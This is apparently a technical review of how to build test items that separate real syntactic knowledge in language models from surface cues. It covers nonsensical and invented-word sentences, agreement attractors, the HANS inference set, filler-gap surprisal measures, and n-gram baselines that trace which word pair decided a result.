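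Replacing the content words does not stop a network from using patterns over short stretches of text, and such patterns could still explain much of the accuracy on nonsense sentences. The LSTM limited to five words scored 85.7% on Russian nonsense, only 3.1 points below the unrestricted LSTM. The difference was 3.3 points in Hebrew, 7.5 in Italian and 15.9 in English. When exactly three words separate the two words that must agree, both fit inside the five-word window. In some Italian items, an adjective between them also has the correct grammatical number, so the network can copy the number from a closer word. A network handles unfamiliar combinations better than the 5-gram model because it can apply what it has learned about one plural noun to others.

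People also find nonsensical sentences harder. Gulordava and colleagues gave the Italian items to native speakers, who chose the right form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsensical ones. Their accuracy fell by 6.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the LSTM. The LSTM's drop is therefore not a clear measure of how much it relied on meaning instead of grammar.

The English average is harder to interpret because it combines two constructions on which accuracy changed in opposite directions. For subjects separated from their verbs by an embedded clause, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonsensical ones. For two verbs joined by a conjunction, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low original score to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be a noun.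 The replacement words were less ambiguous, so the nonsensical sentences were easier. With only 41 original English sentences, a few such cases can considerably change the average.

### Nonsensical primes in PRIME-LM

Sinclair and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they used nonsensical primes in a priming test. They kept the targets plausible but built the primes from nouns that don't suit the verb, as in "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". They also kept the core restrictions on shared and related words.

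In GPT-2 large, the Priming Effect turned negative for active and prepositional-object targets, and shrank but stayed positive for passive and double-object targets. By the standard that Sinclair and colleagues set for the core corpus, this pattern is a bias towards passive and double-object primes, not evidence of structural priming. Passive primes and targets also share the word "by", which further weakens the passive result.

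In the psycholinguistic experiments that Sinclair and colleagues review, by contrast, semantically odd and ungrammatical sentences primed people about as well as normal ones.

One interpretation of the result is that the structure GPT-2 has learned depends on meaning. It may represent a prepositional-object dative partly as "someone gives something to someone", so a sentence about an iron throwing a hero to some chocolate doesn't activate the pattern properly. Sinclair and colleagues lean towards this interpretation and conclude that the model's encoding of structure is not fully independent of plausibility.

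The other reading is that nonsense is unlike the text the model learned from. GPT-2 learned to predict mostly coherent writing, and its predictions may become less reliable in general after a bizarre sentence. If both primes disturbed the predictions equally, the disturbance would cancel in the Priming Effect, but they may not. The oddity appears at the verb in "The newspaper grabbed the pot", but only at the last word in "The pot was grabbed by the newspaper". This might partly explain why passive primes came out ahead, though nobody seems to have tested it.

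Informal tests in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) fit the idea that nonsense is unfamiliar to models trained only to predict text. Such models could write implausible sentences ("A cat barks at the dog") but struggled to write meaningless ones. GPT-5, which had further training as an assistant, could write meaningless sentences as well as adults can.

However, models' internal states still contain most of the information about grammaticality when sentences are nonsensical. SCaMP, a set of minimal pairs introduced in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), has a plausible and an implausible version with identical structures and different words. Li and Kim fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of 25 models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the plausible version. On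 the implausible version, accuracy fell by 1.06 percentage points on average and by at most 4.34. These results concern internal states within one sentence, so they don't explain why structure failed to carry over from a nonsensical prime to the next sentence.

### Invented words

Random real words still have associations, and each appears in many of the model's training sentences. Test designers can reduce these associations by inventing words. The best-known example is the "wug" test, which asks people for the plural of a made-up noun. Sentences with invented words are often called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

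In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took invented words from a database, gave them regular English endings and substituted them for words in a treebank. One resulting sentence was "I povicated your briticists very much". A reader can still tell from its ending that "povicated" is a past-tense verb, and from its ending and the word "your" that "briticists" is a plural noun. The substitution removes what the model had learned about the original words but leaves the endings, function words and word order in place.

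Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested probes, small programs trained to recover a sentence's structure from a language model's internal states. One type of probe scored 15.4 points lower on Jabberwocky sentences than on normal ones, averaged over three models. With BERT, a Transformer from 2018, it still scored 20.4 points higher on Jabberwocky than a baseline with no information about context. The researchers drew no conclusions about the models from the drop, because they had trained the probes on normal sentences and this might have caused it.

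In more recent tests on large models, invented words also lowered scores without bringing them down to chance. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hierarchical grammars, which are based on phrase structure, with artificial ones based on word position. Models did better on the hierarchical grammars, but sentences from those grammars also resemble ordinary text, so the advantage could come from familiarity. With invented words, the advantage became significantly smaller but persisted across the models. Familiarity could still explain some of the remaining advantage, since the order of the function words and endings is also typical of ordinary text.

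*CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand what a construction means. When invented words replaced the content words, scores dropped markedly for every construction, but less for the two motion constructions, which contain function words that help identify them. This suggests that models rely on function words when the content words are uninformative, so function words may account for much of a model's success on Jabberwocky sentences.

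*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented words to rule out memorised combinations of particular words, but a model could still have memorised the frame around them. The models accepted new combinations that the grammar allows, but they didn't avoid the ones that speakers avoid because English has an established alternative.

Invented words also bring problems of their own:

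- **Resemblance to real words.** *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), a wug test in four languages, uses words made by changing the first consonant of a real one. This keeps them natural, but most of the real word is still visible.
- **Associations with sounds and spellings.** People draw on these even for words that don't exist, while large language models show little sensitivity to them, according to *Pseudowords as probes* (2026). Invented words may therefore be emptier for the model than for the people it is compared with.
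- **Number of tokens.** A model may split "gorps" into one more token than "gorp". The extra token adds surprisal, which favours the shorter form whatever the subject. The remedy is again to balance singular and plural subjects.

### One sentence in three versions

The model has to choose the plural form of the last word in each of these sentences:

- Plausible: "The dogs in the neighbourhood often bark."
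- Nonsensical: "The opinions in the kettle slowly arrive."
- Invented words: "The plobs in the trenk dabbly gorp."

| Information that could lead to the plural | Plausible | Nonsensical | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first noun suits the verb and the second doesn't | Yes | Only by accident | No |
| The plural verb form is the more frequent one | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| The model has learned that the first word after "the" is a plural noun | Yes | Yes | No |
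| The first noun ends in "-s" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The" and "in" show where the phrases begin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The task requires some of this information. Nobody could find the subject of the third sentence without the ending on "plobs" and the word "in", so a test that removed them would have no right answer. The last row is a weakness, though, because a model that always matches the verb to the first noun passes all three versions, and no change of vocabulary can expose that strategy.

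### When to run both versions

Both plausible and nonsensical sentences are worth testing when the constructions being compared call for different kinds of words, as subject and object relatives do, or when a model could find the answer from meaning alone. If the compared sentences contain the same content words and meaning doesn't favour either, plausible sentences are probably enough. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a poor test item because linguists have quoted it so often that a model has probably seen it.

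The plausible and nonsensical versions of a test should have the same structures and differ only in their words, as in SCaMP. Comparing scores on Zorro, whose sentences are deliberately implausible, with scores on BLiMP would not measure the effect of plausibility, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

If a model does about equally well on plausible and nonsensical sentences, it didn't need plausible vocabulary to pass. If it does worse on the nonsensical ones, the size of the drop means little unless the designer also knows how far people drop on the same items and how well a simple baseline does on the nonsensical ones. The Italian LSTM dropped about as far as people did and stayed more than 30 points above the 5-gram model, so its drop is weak evidence that it lacks syntax. A model that fell to the baseline's level would have shown no evidence of syntax on those items, even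 if it had scored very well on the plausible ones.

That still wouldn't show that the model lacks syntax, because its performance might have suffered only because the nonsense was unfamiliar. One way to check is to train a model on nonsense. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) trained separate models on ordinary text and on text with the content words replaced at random, then tested each model on its own kind of text. If the model trained on nonsense does well, this shows that a model can learn the structure without help from meaning, but not that the model trained on ordinary text learned it that way.

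An easier check for priming would be to put an unrelated nonsensical sentence before a plausible prime. If the Priming Effect remained, it would be less likely that the PRIME-LM result arose because nonsense disturbs the model in general.

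## Building items that set the surface cue against the grammar

To detect a model that always matches the verb to the first noun in the sentence, a designer needs sentences in which the first noun differs in number from the subject. Making a particular shortcut give the wrong answer in this way is the strongest control a designer can build into the items themselves. A model that relies on the shortcut will score close to 0%, which gives the designer good reason to suspect that shortcut. If the shortcut merely didn't help, the model would score about 50%, the same as a model that has learned nothing.

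### Three agreement items and two linear rules

The table applies two rules of word order to three unfinished sentences. "Nearest" means nearest before the verb.

| Item | Correct verb | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is (wrong) | are |
| The man that the girls … | like | like | likes (wrong) |
| The farmer that the keys to the cabinet … | belong to | belongs to (wrong) | belongs to (wrong) |

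In the keys item, "cabinet" is an attractor, so the nearest-noun rule fails. In the second item, the verb belongs to the relative clause, in which "girls" is the subject and "man" is the object, so the first-noun rule fails. In the farmer item, the phrase containing the attractor is inside a relative clause, so both rules fail.

The correct verb is plural in all three items, so a model could pass by choosing the plural whenever any earlier noun is plural. The test therefore also needs versions with singular and plural swapped, all of which this rule gets wrong: "The key to the cabinets is", "the men that the girl likes" and "the farmers that the key to the cabinets belongs to".

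Linzen and colleagues built a small set of items in which a single function word determines which noun the verb agrees with. The next verb agrees with "toys" after "The toys of the boy", but with "boy" after "The toys that the boy". The nouns and their order are the same, so no rule based only on the nouns can get both right. An LSTM trained to predict the number of the coming verb made no mistakes on 40 items with "of" and three on 40 items with "that". It did worse when the clause was longer. For example, it wrongly predicted a plural verb after "The houses that the man from the office across the street".

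### Attractors in natural text

For their main experiment in 2016, Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and trained the LSTM on 9% of them. It chose the wrong grammatical number for the verb in only 0.83% of the test sentences. The baseline network given only the nouns did nearly as well.

The gap between the LSTM and the noun-only baseline was much clearer when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a case the nearest-noun rule always gets wrong. On these sentences, the LSTM had an error rate of 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, compared with 46.4% for the baseline.

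To study several attractors at once, the researchers kept only sentences in which all the nouns between subject and verb had the same number. They would keep "The roses in the vase by the door are red" but exclude "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red", because "chairs" is plural like the subject and the nearest-noun rule would therefore give the correct verb. With four attractors, the LSTM's error rate rose to 17.6%, compared with 84% for a noun-only baseline.

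The LSTM still depended heavily on function words. With one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when no relative clause came between subject and verb, 9.9% when the clause began with a word such as "that", and 25% when the clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". English speakers also use "that" to find the start of a clause, so this reliance is legitimate, but a test with "that" in every relative clause is easy.

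Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A very large one for its time made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement. Gulordava and colleagues soon contradicted this by getting high accuracy in four languages from LSTMs trained only to predict the next word, as the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts.

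### HANS: when shared words mislead

The same approach works outside agreement. In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right just by checking that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but it would then also wrongly accept the hypothesis "The actor was paid by the judge".

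McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to catch systems that do this. Like the test of the LSTM that predicted a verb's number, it measures a trained classifier's decisions rather than sentence probabilities. It targets three shortcuts. The last column shows how many examples support and contradict each shortcut in MNLI, the large collection of pairs that McCoy et al. used to train their systems.

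| Shortcut | Assumption | Item on which it fails | MNLI: for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

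Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. Training on MNLI does little to penalize any of them. Even among the 261 counterexamples, 133 have a negative word in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a system can handle those with another shortcut based on negation.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. In the lexical-overlap items, the premise never contained the hypothesis as an unbroken stretch, and in the subsequence items, it never contained the hypothesis as a complete phrase. They chose nouns that could do or undergo almost any of the actions, so that plausibility would not reveal the answer, and avoided pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student". Where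 an item depended on the kinds of phrase a verb can take, they used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant pattern.

On the items where the shortcut works, all four systems tested scored at least 95% for lexical overlap and subsequences, and close to 95% or higher for constituents. The table gives accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs and on the HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

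| System | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (receives a parse of each sentence) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Averaged over all the items, these systems scored a little over 50%, as if they were guessing. Only separate scores for the items where entailment was correct and those where it wasn't show that the systems almost always answered "entailment". Online workers scored 76% overall, with 75% on the first group and 77% on the second, so the shortcuts are unlikely to explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

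A low score on HANS does not show that a system lacks syntactic information. SPINN received the phrase structure in its input and still failed. BERT does well on agreement, which requires it to distinguish subjects from objects, yet it got 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators"). McCoy and colleagues think that BERT had the relevant information, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference.

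Further training supports this. BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS after 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% of MNLI's original size, were added to its MNLI training data. To check whether it had only memorised the templates, some were withheld from training. BERT handled several of the withheld kinds well, including subject-object swaps, but it did poorly on passives. When the added pairs contained only passives that entailed the hypothesis, it got 0% on passives that didn't, and vice versa. It had apparently learned to use the presence of a passive as a new shortcut. On a separate set of comparative sentences, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on misleading items from 28 to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26 to 33% when they were long.

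Replacing the words with another notation doesn't necessarily help. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) trained models on diagrams of each sentence's meaning instead of its text. These models favoured entailment even more than models trained on text, perhaps because the diagrams of premise and hypothesis also overlap.

### Newer models on HANS

Large models no longer fail uniformly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several chat models on HANS items without worked examples. Each cell lists accuracy for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order.

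| Model | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 95.8 / 96.7% | 100.0 / 73.5 / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 88.6 / 77.9% | 97.7 / 48.6 / 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 57.9 / 48.8% | 96.2 / 73.9 / 75.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0 / 99.7 / 95.9% | 42.2 / 6.0 / 0.8% |

GPT-4 clearly no longer relied on shared words alone, but it still missed about a quarter of the misleading subsequence items. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on misleading constituent items to 94.0% but lowered its score on misleading subsequences to 61.3%. Mistral-7B's results show why the test needs true entailments as well as misleading items. It beat Gemini-Pro on misleading subsequences and constituents, but it also rejected around half of the true entailments, so it may have been biased towards answering "no". All of these models are now several generations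 old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

Worked examples in the prompt can help or harm. Three examples from MNLI cut LLaMA2-Chat-70B's scores on the misleading items from between 35 and 54% to under 4%. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that even one example greatly improved the HANS scores of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had no chat training. The difference may arise because its examples came from each benchmark's own data, whereas MNLI examples mostly support the shortcuts. Larger models also did better. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain its HANS results, because the researchers found almost no HANS text in the training data they checked.

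Small models still score poorly on these tests. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of misleading item. The best training method shown for reducing its use of shortcuts raised these scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, scored 52.3% on HANS as a whole. Strengthening the parts of the network that link question words to gaps raised this to 54.9%. This small gain suggests that the model has some structural information it doesn't fully use.

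Designers can set plausibility against grammar in the same way. In "the dog the cat chased", the cat did the chasing, although a reader relying on general knowledge might guess the dog. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares plausible and implausible versions of sentences that nest such clauses inside one another. Without step-by-step reasoning, the median gap between the two versions was 26.8 percentage points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek.

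### Questions and gaps: the two-by-two design

Some grammatical contrasts change which words can come next, so the designer can't compare two forms of one verb. Take "I know what the plumber repaired yesterday". Linguists call "what" a filler, and the place after "repaired" where an object would normally stand is its gap. A gap needs a filler, and a filler needs a gap. Changing each one separately gives four sentences:

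| | Gap after "repaired" | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler ("what") | I know what the plumber repaired yesterday. | I know what the plumber repaired the sink yesterday. (ungrammatical) |
| No filler ("that") | I know that the plumber repaired yesterday. (ungrammatical) | I know that the plumber repaired the sink yesterday. |

The surface cue is the word after the verb. "Repaired the" is a much more common pair than "repaired yesterday", so a model that has learned only word pairs will give a higher probability to "the sink" in both rows, which is correct only in the bottom row.

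Write S for the surprisal of the words after "repaired". For each row, the preference for a gap is

Δ = S(the sink) − S(yesterday)

and the measure of grammatical knowledge is the difference between these two differences:

difference of differences = Δ(what) − Δ(that)

A positive result means that the model gives a gap a higher probability, relative to no gap, after "what" than after "that". Suppose, with invented figures, that "the sink" has a surprisal of 8 bits after "what" and 3 after "that", and that "yesterday" has 9 after "what" and 13 after "that". Then Δ(what) is 8 − 9 = −1, Δ(that) is 3 − 13 = −10, and the result is −1 − (−10) = 9 bits. "The sink" is still slightly more probable than "yesterday" after "what", but the difference is much smaller than after "that".

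Each surprisal can be treated as the sum of three terms: u for the word itself, v for the general effect of having "what" or "that" earlier in the sentence, and i for the interaction between the two. Within each row, v is the same for both words, so it cancels in Δ. Both rows then contain u(the sink) − u(yesterday), which cancels when one Δ is subtracted from the other, leaving only the i terms. If "yesterday" were rarer and its surprisal were 6 bits higher in both rows, the result would still be 9. For a model that uses only the previous word, the two rows are identical and the result is zero.

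### The case for comparing minimal pairs directly

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) argue in *Exploring Gaps in the APS* that the cancellation has a drawback. They reexamined a study by Lan, Chemla and Katzir, who had used this measure on a harder construction and concluded that language models mostly fail to learn it. The construction has two gaps for one filler, as in "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon", where "who" is the object of both "talking to" and "bother". The gap after "talking to" is called parasitic because it is acceptable only if the other gap is there too.

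For this item, GPT-2's surprisals were:

| | "you" after "bother" (no second gap) | "soon" after "bother" (second gap) |
|---|---|---|
| "who", gap after "talking to" | 4.14 bits | 22.98 bits |
| "that", "Jennifer" after "talking to" | 5.77 bits | 23.34 bits |

The preference for a gap is −18.84 bits with "who" and −17.57 with "that", so the difference of differences is −1.27 and the model fails. Pistotti and colleagues point out that "you" is a far more common word than "soon", which overwhelms the preference in each row. Over the 8,064 items, such differences averaged about 11.5 bits. Subtraction reduces this problem, but the sentences with "that" also have "Jennifer" in the first gap, so two things change between the rows and we can't tell from the result which one mattered.

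They recommend comparing the same word after "who" and after "that", a method they take from Wilcox, Futrell and Levy. In the plumber example, "yesterday" should be less surprising after "what" than after "that" (9 − 13 = −4 with the invented figures), and "the sink" should be more surprising (8 − 3 = +5). The difference between these results is again 9, because the two methods rearrange the same four numbers. Direct comparison keeps the two differences separate, so it can reveal a model that has learned that fillers need gaps but not that gaps need fillers.

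Pistotti and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 generate new items, checked them by hand and kept 33. Each had eight versions, one for each combination of filler, first gap and second gap. One grammatical version is "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely". The table shows how much "who" changed GPT-2's surprisal at the critical words, compared with "that".

| Gap after "about" | Gap after "damage" | Change in surprisal |
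|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −2.61 bits |
| No | Yes | −3.50 bits |
| Yes | No | +1.32 bits |
| No | No | +4.22 bits |

All four changes were statistically significant. "Who" made a second gap less surprising and an ordinary object more surprising, whether or not the first gap was there. The opposite signs matter because comparing one word in two contexts cancels u but not v. If "who" simply made everything after it harder to predict, all four changes would be positive.

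GPT-2 also did better on the new items under the old measure, the difference of differences, passing 87.9% of them compared with 68.8% of the original set. The model and formula were the same, so this is better evidence for writing items carefully than for using a new measure. Some of the original sentences may have been ambiguous. For example, "Bob's talking to" can also be read as "Bob is talking to".

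Neither method rules out the shortcut of accepting a missing object after any earlier "who". A model using this shortcut would get all four signs right. A designer could make the shortcut fail with the sentence "I know who said that the plumber repaired yesterday", which is ungrammatical because "who" is already the subject of "said" and "repaired" still needs an object.

### Taking a noun's number from a picture

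Attractors put the nearest noun in conflict with the grammar, but text still offers other evidence about a noun's number. "Dogs" often occurs with "are" and "bark", and it ends in "-s". In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (September 2026), Studdiford and Misra removed this evidence by teaching models new nouns from pictures.

The researchers used the versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 and 4 billion parameters, which accept both images and text. They gave each model two new words, a singular and a plural, as single units with no visible spelling, so the model couldn't use a plural ending. Pictures of one imaginary creature went with the singular and pictures of two with the plural. The captions were identical apart from the new word ("Look at the …"), so only the picture showed the number. Training changed only the models' internal representations of the new words. In a comparison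 condition, the models learned the words without pictures, from text that revealed the number, such as "One …" and "Several …".

Each test sentence began with "The", an adjective and the new noun, followed by zero to three phrases such as "near the cabinets" and then a singular or plural verb. Every noun in those phrases was an attractor. There were 700 pairs for each number of attractors, 2,800 in total. The researchers repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

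Both models scored above chance at every number of attractors, whether they had learned the nouns from pictures or from text. Accuracy fell as attractors were added and was lower than for real nouns. The smaller model's overall accuracy on nouns learned from pictures was 74.4%. It was 67.4% when the pictures showed a different creature and 69.5% when they showed pink blobs on a white background.

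The result rules out memorised pairs of the new noun and particular verbs, since the model never saw any. In sentences with at least one attractor, the nearest-noun rule would score 0%, so the result rules that out too. However, the new words' representations moved towards those of real nouns with the same number, so a new plural could inherit whatever the model had learned about which verbs tend to follow plural nouns. That requires the model to have a general category of plural nouns, as Studdiford and Misra claim, but it doesn't require phrase structure. The subject was also the first noun in every test sentence, so a model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would pass them all.

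### Shortcuts the designer didn't think of

Two of BLiMP's subject-verb agreement paradigms contain attractors, and an n-gram model scores far below chance on them. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that the subject is always the first noun, so these items can't distinguish a model that has learned phrase structure from one that has learned to make the verb agree with the first noun.

Even the farmer item has this weakness. The rule "agree with the first noun after 'that', or with the first noun in the sentence if there is no 'that'" gives the right verb for the keys, girls and farmer items, and for all three mirror images. It fails on "The farmer that the keys belong to is tall", where it picks "are". If the rule were amended to return to the first noun once the relative clause has had its verb, the designer would need another item. No finite set of items excludes every such rule,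 but each amendment makes the rule more like a description of clauses, so a model's success on a varied set is harder to explain without syntax.

A designer can list the likely shortcuts before generating any sentences, work out which answer each one gives on every template, and add templates until each shortcut fails on at least one. Hand-written rules can do this for shortcuts based on nouns and positions. They are less useful for cues that depend on how often particular words occur together, which a designer is unlikely to spot by reading the items.

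## Running an n-gram baseline, and finding the word pair that decides the result

An n-gram model can expose surface cues because it learns only how often short sequences of words occur. To use one as a baseline, a researcher trains it on ordinary text and tests it on the same items as the language model. If the n-gram model passes, the researcher can find which sequence decided the result, because every probability comes from a few counts.

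The clearest published example comes from a dispute about how children learn to form questions. English turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "is" or "can", to the front. "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" has two auxiliaries, and the one that moves belongs to the main clause:

- Grammatical: "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?"
- Ungrammatical: "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?"

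The rule depends on phrase structure, since moving the first "is" gives the ungrammatical version. Chomsky argued that children hear few or no questions of this kind and still get them right, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, replied that ordinary speech to children contains indirect statistical evidence for the correct form. They trained a bigram model on 10,705 utterances adults addressed to children aged 13 to 21 months. None was a question with a relative clause inside its subject. They tested the model on 100 pairs such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "Is the lady who there is eating?", and it chose the grammatical version in 96.

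Reali and Christiansen took this success as evidence about what children could learn from speech. It also means that a language model could pass the same 100 pairs without any knowledge of syntax.

### How the bigram model scores a question

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment to find out how the model did so well. They used the same formulas. Write c(x) for the number of times x occurs in the training corpus and N for the number of words in the corpus. The probability of the word w after the word v is then

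P(w | v) = 0.5 × c(v w) / c(v) + 0.5 × c(w) / N

The first half is the fraction of v's occurrences in which w comes next. The second half is the overall frequency of w. Adding it is a form of smoothing, which gives some probability to sequences that never occurred in the corpus. Without smoothing, a single unseen pair would give the whole sentence a probability of zero. Only 32% of the word pairs in the test sentences occurred in the corpus, so most comparisons would have been between two sentences with zero probability.

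The score of a sentence is its cross-entropy:

H(sentence) = −(1/T) × log₂ [P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₂) × … × P(w_T | w_T₋₁)]

T is the number of words in the sentence, so this is essentially the average surprisal per word. The two versions of each question have the same length, so the one with the lower cross-entropy is more probable.

### Six word pairs, four of which cancel

One of the sentence pairs Kam and colleagues tested was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Both versions begin with "Is the little boy who", so the word pairs in that opening contribute equally to both scores, and only three word pairs in each version can make a difference. The table gives their smoothed probabilities, multiplied by 1,000, with the two halves of the formula shown separately.

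| Version | After "who" | Next pair | Last pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | "who is": 127.66 + 7.18 = 134.84 | "is crying": 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | "crying hurt": 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | "who crying": 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | "crying is": 0 + 7.18 = 7.18 | "is hurt": 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |

(Kam and colleagues label these values as multiplied by 100,000, but their counts fit a factor of 1,000. The ratios are the same either way.)

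Five of the six pairs never occurred in the corpus, so their probabilities depend only on the frequency of the second word. "Is crying" and "who crying" both end in "crying" and get 0.04, so they cancel. "Crying hurt" and "is hurt" cancel too, because both end in "hurt". The remaining pairs are "who is" at 134.84 and "crying is" at 7.18, so the grammatical question is about 19 times as probable as the ungrammatical one.

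The 127.66 comes from just 12 occurrences of "who is". The corpus contained "who" 47 times, and half of 12/47 is 0.12766. If "who is" had never occurred, its value would have been 7.18, the same as for "crying is", and the two questions would have tied.

### Where "who is" came from

The speech was addressed to very young children, so Kam and colleagues were surprised that it seemed to contain enough relative clauses to make "who is" common. They searched by hand and found only 19 relative clauses introduced by a word such as "who" or "that", none of which contained "who is" or "that is". All 12 occurrences of "who is" were in ordinary questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 of "that is" were in sentences such as "That is a rose."

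The model had therefore learned nothing about relative clauses that helped it here. English uses "who" both to ask questions and to introduce relative clauses, and a bigram model can't tell the two uses apart. *Statistics vs. UG in language acquisition*, an earlier abstract by the same researchers, reports 3 uses of "who" in relative clauses and 44 as a question word. For "that", it reports 14 uses in relative clauses and 778 other uses.

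### Six experiments with the same method

In their replication, Kam and colleagues used 9,643 utterances from the same collection and wrote 100 new question pairs. The model got 87 right, and they traced 80 of those to the word pair "who is" or "that is". They then ran five more experiments in which this cue was missing or no longer helped.

| Test | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
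| Replication | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| "Who" and "that" relabelled "who-rel" and "that-rel" in relative clauses | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| "Who" and "that" replaced by "the" in relative clauses | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Object relatives: "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Questions with "do": "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions that move the main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

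The Dutch test had 40 pairs and the others had 100. In the two tests with altered words, Kam and colleagues changed both the training corpus and the test questions. Relabelling the relative pronouns shows how the model would do in a language that is like English except that its relative pronouns look like no other word, as in Finnish or Hebrew. Replacing them with "the" imitates a language such as German, where relative pronouns overlap with determiners.

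After relabelling, the model was wrong twice as often as right. The ungrammatical version probably had the advantage because two of its three distinguishing pairs could be common ones, such as "there is" and "is happy". In the grammatical version, "who-rel is" could no longer be common.

The questions with "do" show that the frequency of single words can decide the result. The ungrammatical version of the example is "Does the boy who play the drum wants a cookie?" None of the pairs "who plays", "who play", "drum want" and "drum wants" occurred in the corpus, so their values depend on how common each verb form was. "Play" was about 49 times as common as "plays", which favours the ungrammatical version, but "want" was about 12 times as common as "wants", which favours the grammatical one. With the remaining pairs included, the ungrammatical question is about three times as probable.

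The n-gram model's failure on object relatives is less clear than its 35% accuracy suggests. It didn't favour either version in 50 of the 100 pairs, and it got 35 of the other 50 right. That 70% would be unlikely by chance, so some weaker cue may favour the grammatical version here, although it is too rare in this corpus to decide most pairs.

Kam and colleagues caution that their results show only that a bigram model succeeds on one narrow type of question, not that the speech children hear is too poor to learn from. They add that children might benefit from the double use of "who", but they know of no evidence that languages without such overlaps are harder to learn.

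### When a word pair becomes a marker

Kam and colleagues give two conditions under which a bigram model is likely to pass a test of this kind:

- A word pair appears fairly regularly in the grammatical sentences and not in the ungrammatical ones.
- The model gives this pair a high probability compared with the other pairs in the sentences.

A marker bigram is a word pair that meets both conditions. "Who is" and "that is" met the first because the template gave every grammatical question the form "Is … who/that is …" and put some other word after "who" or "that" in every ungrammatical one. They met the second because they ranked second and seventh in probability among the 391 different pairs that distinguished the two versions.

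A designer can check the first condition before training anything, by listing the word pairs that occur only in the grammatical sentences and counting how many items contain each. Checking the second condition requires counts from a corpus.

If the baseline passes, the next step is to trace its success:

1. For each item, list the sequences that occur in only one of the two sentences, and cancel those with equal probabilities.
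2. Find the sequence that contributes most to the difference, give it the value it would have if it had never occurred in the corpus, and see whether the choice changes.
3. Count how many correct choices depend on each sequence.
4. Look up the sentences in the corpus that contain the most important ones.

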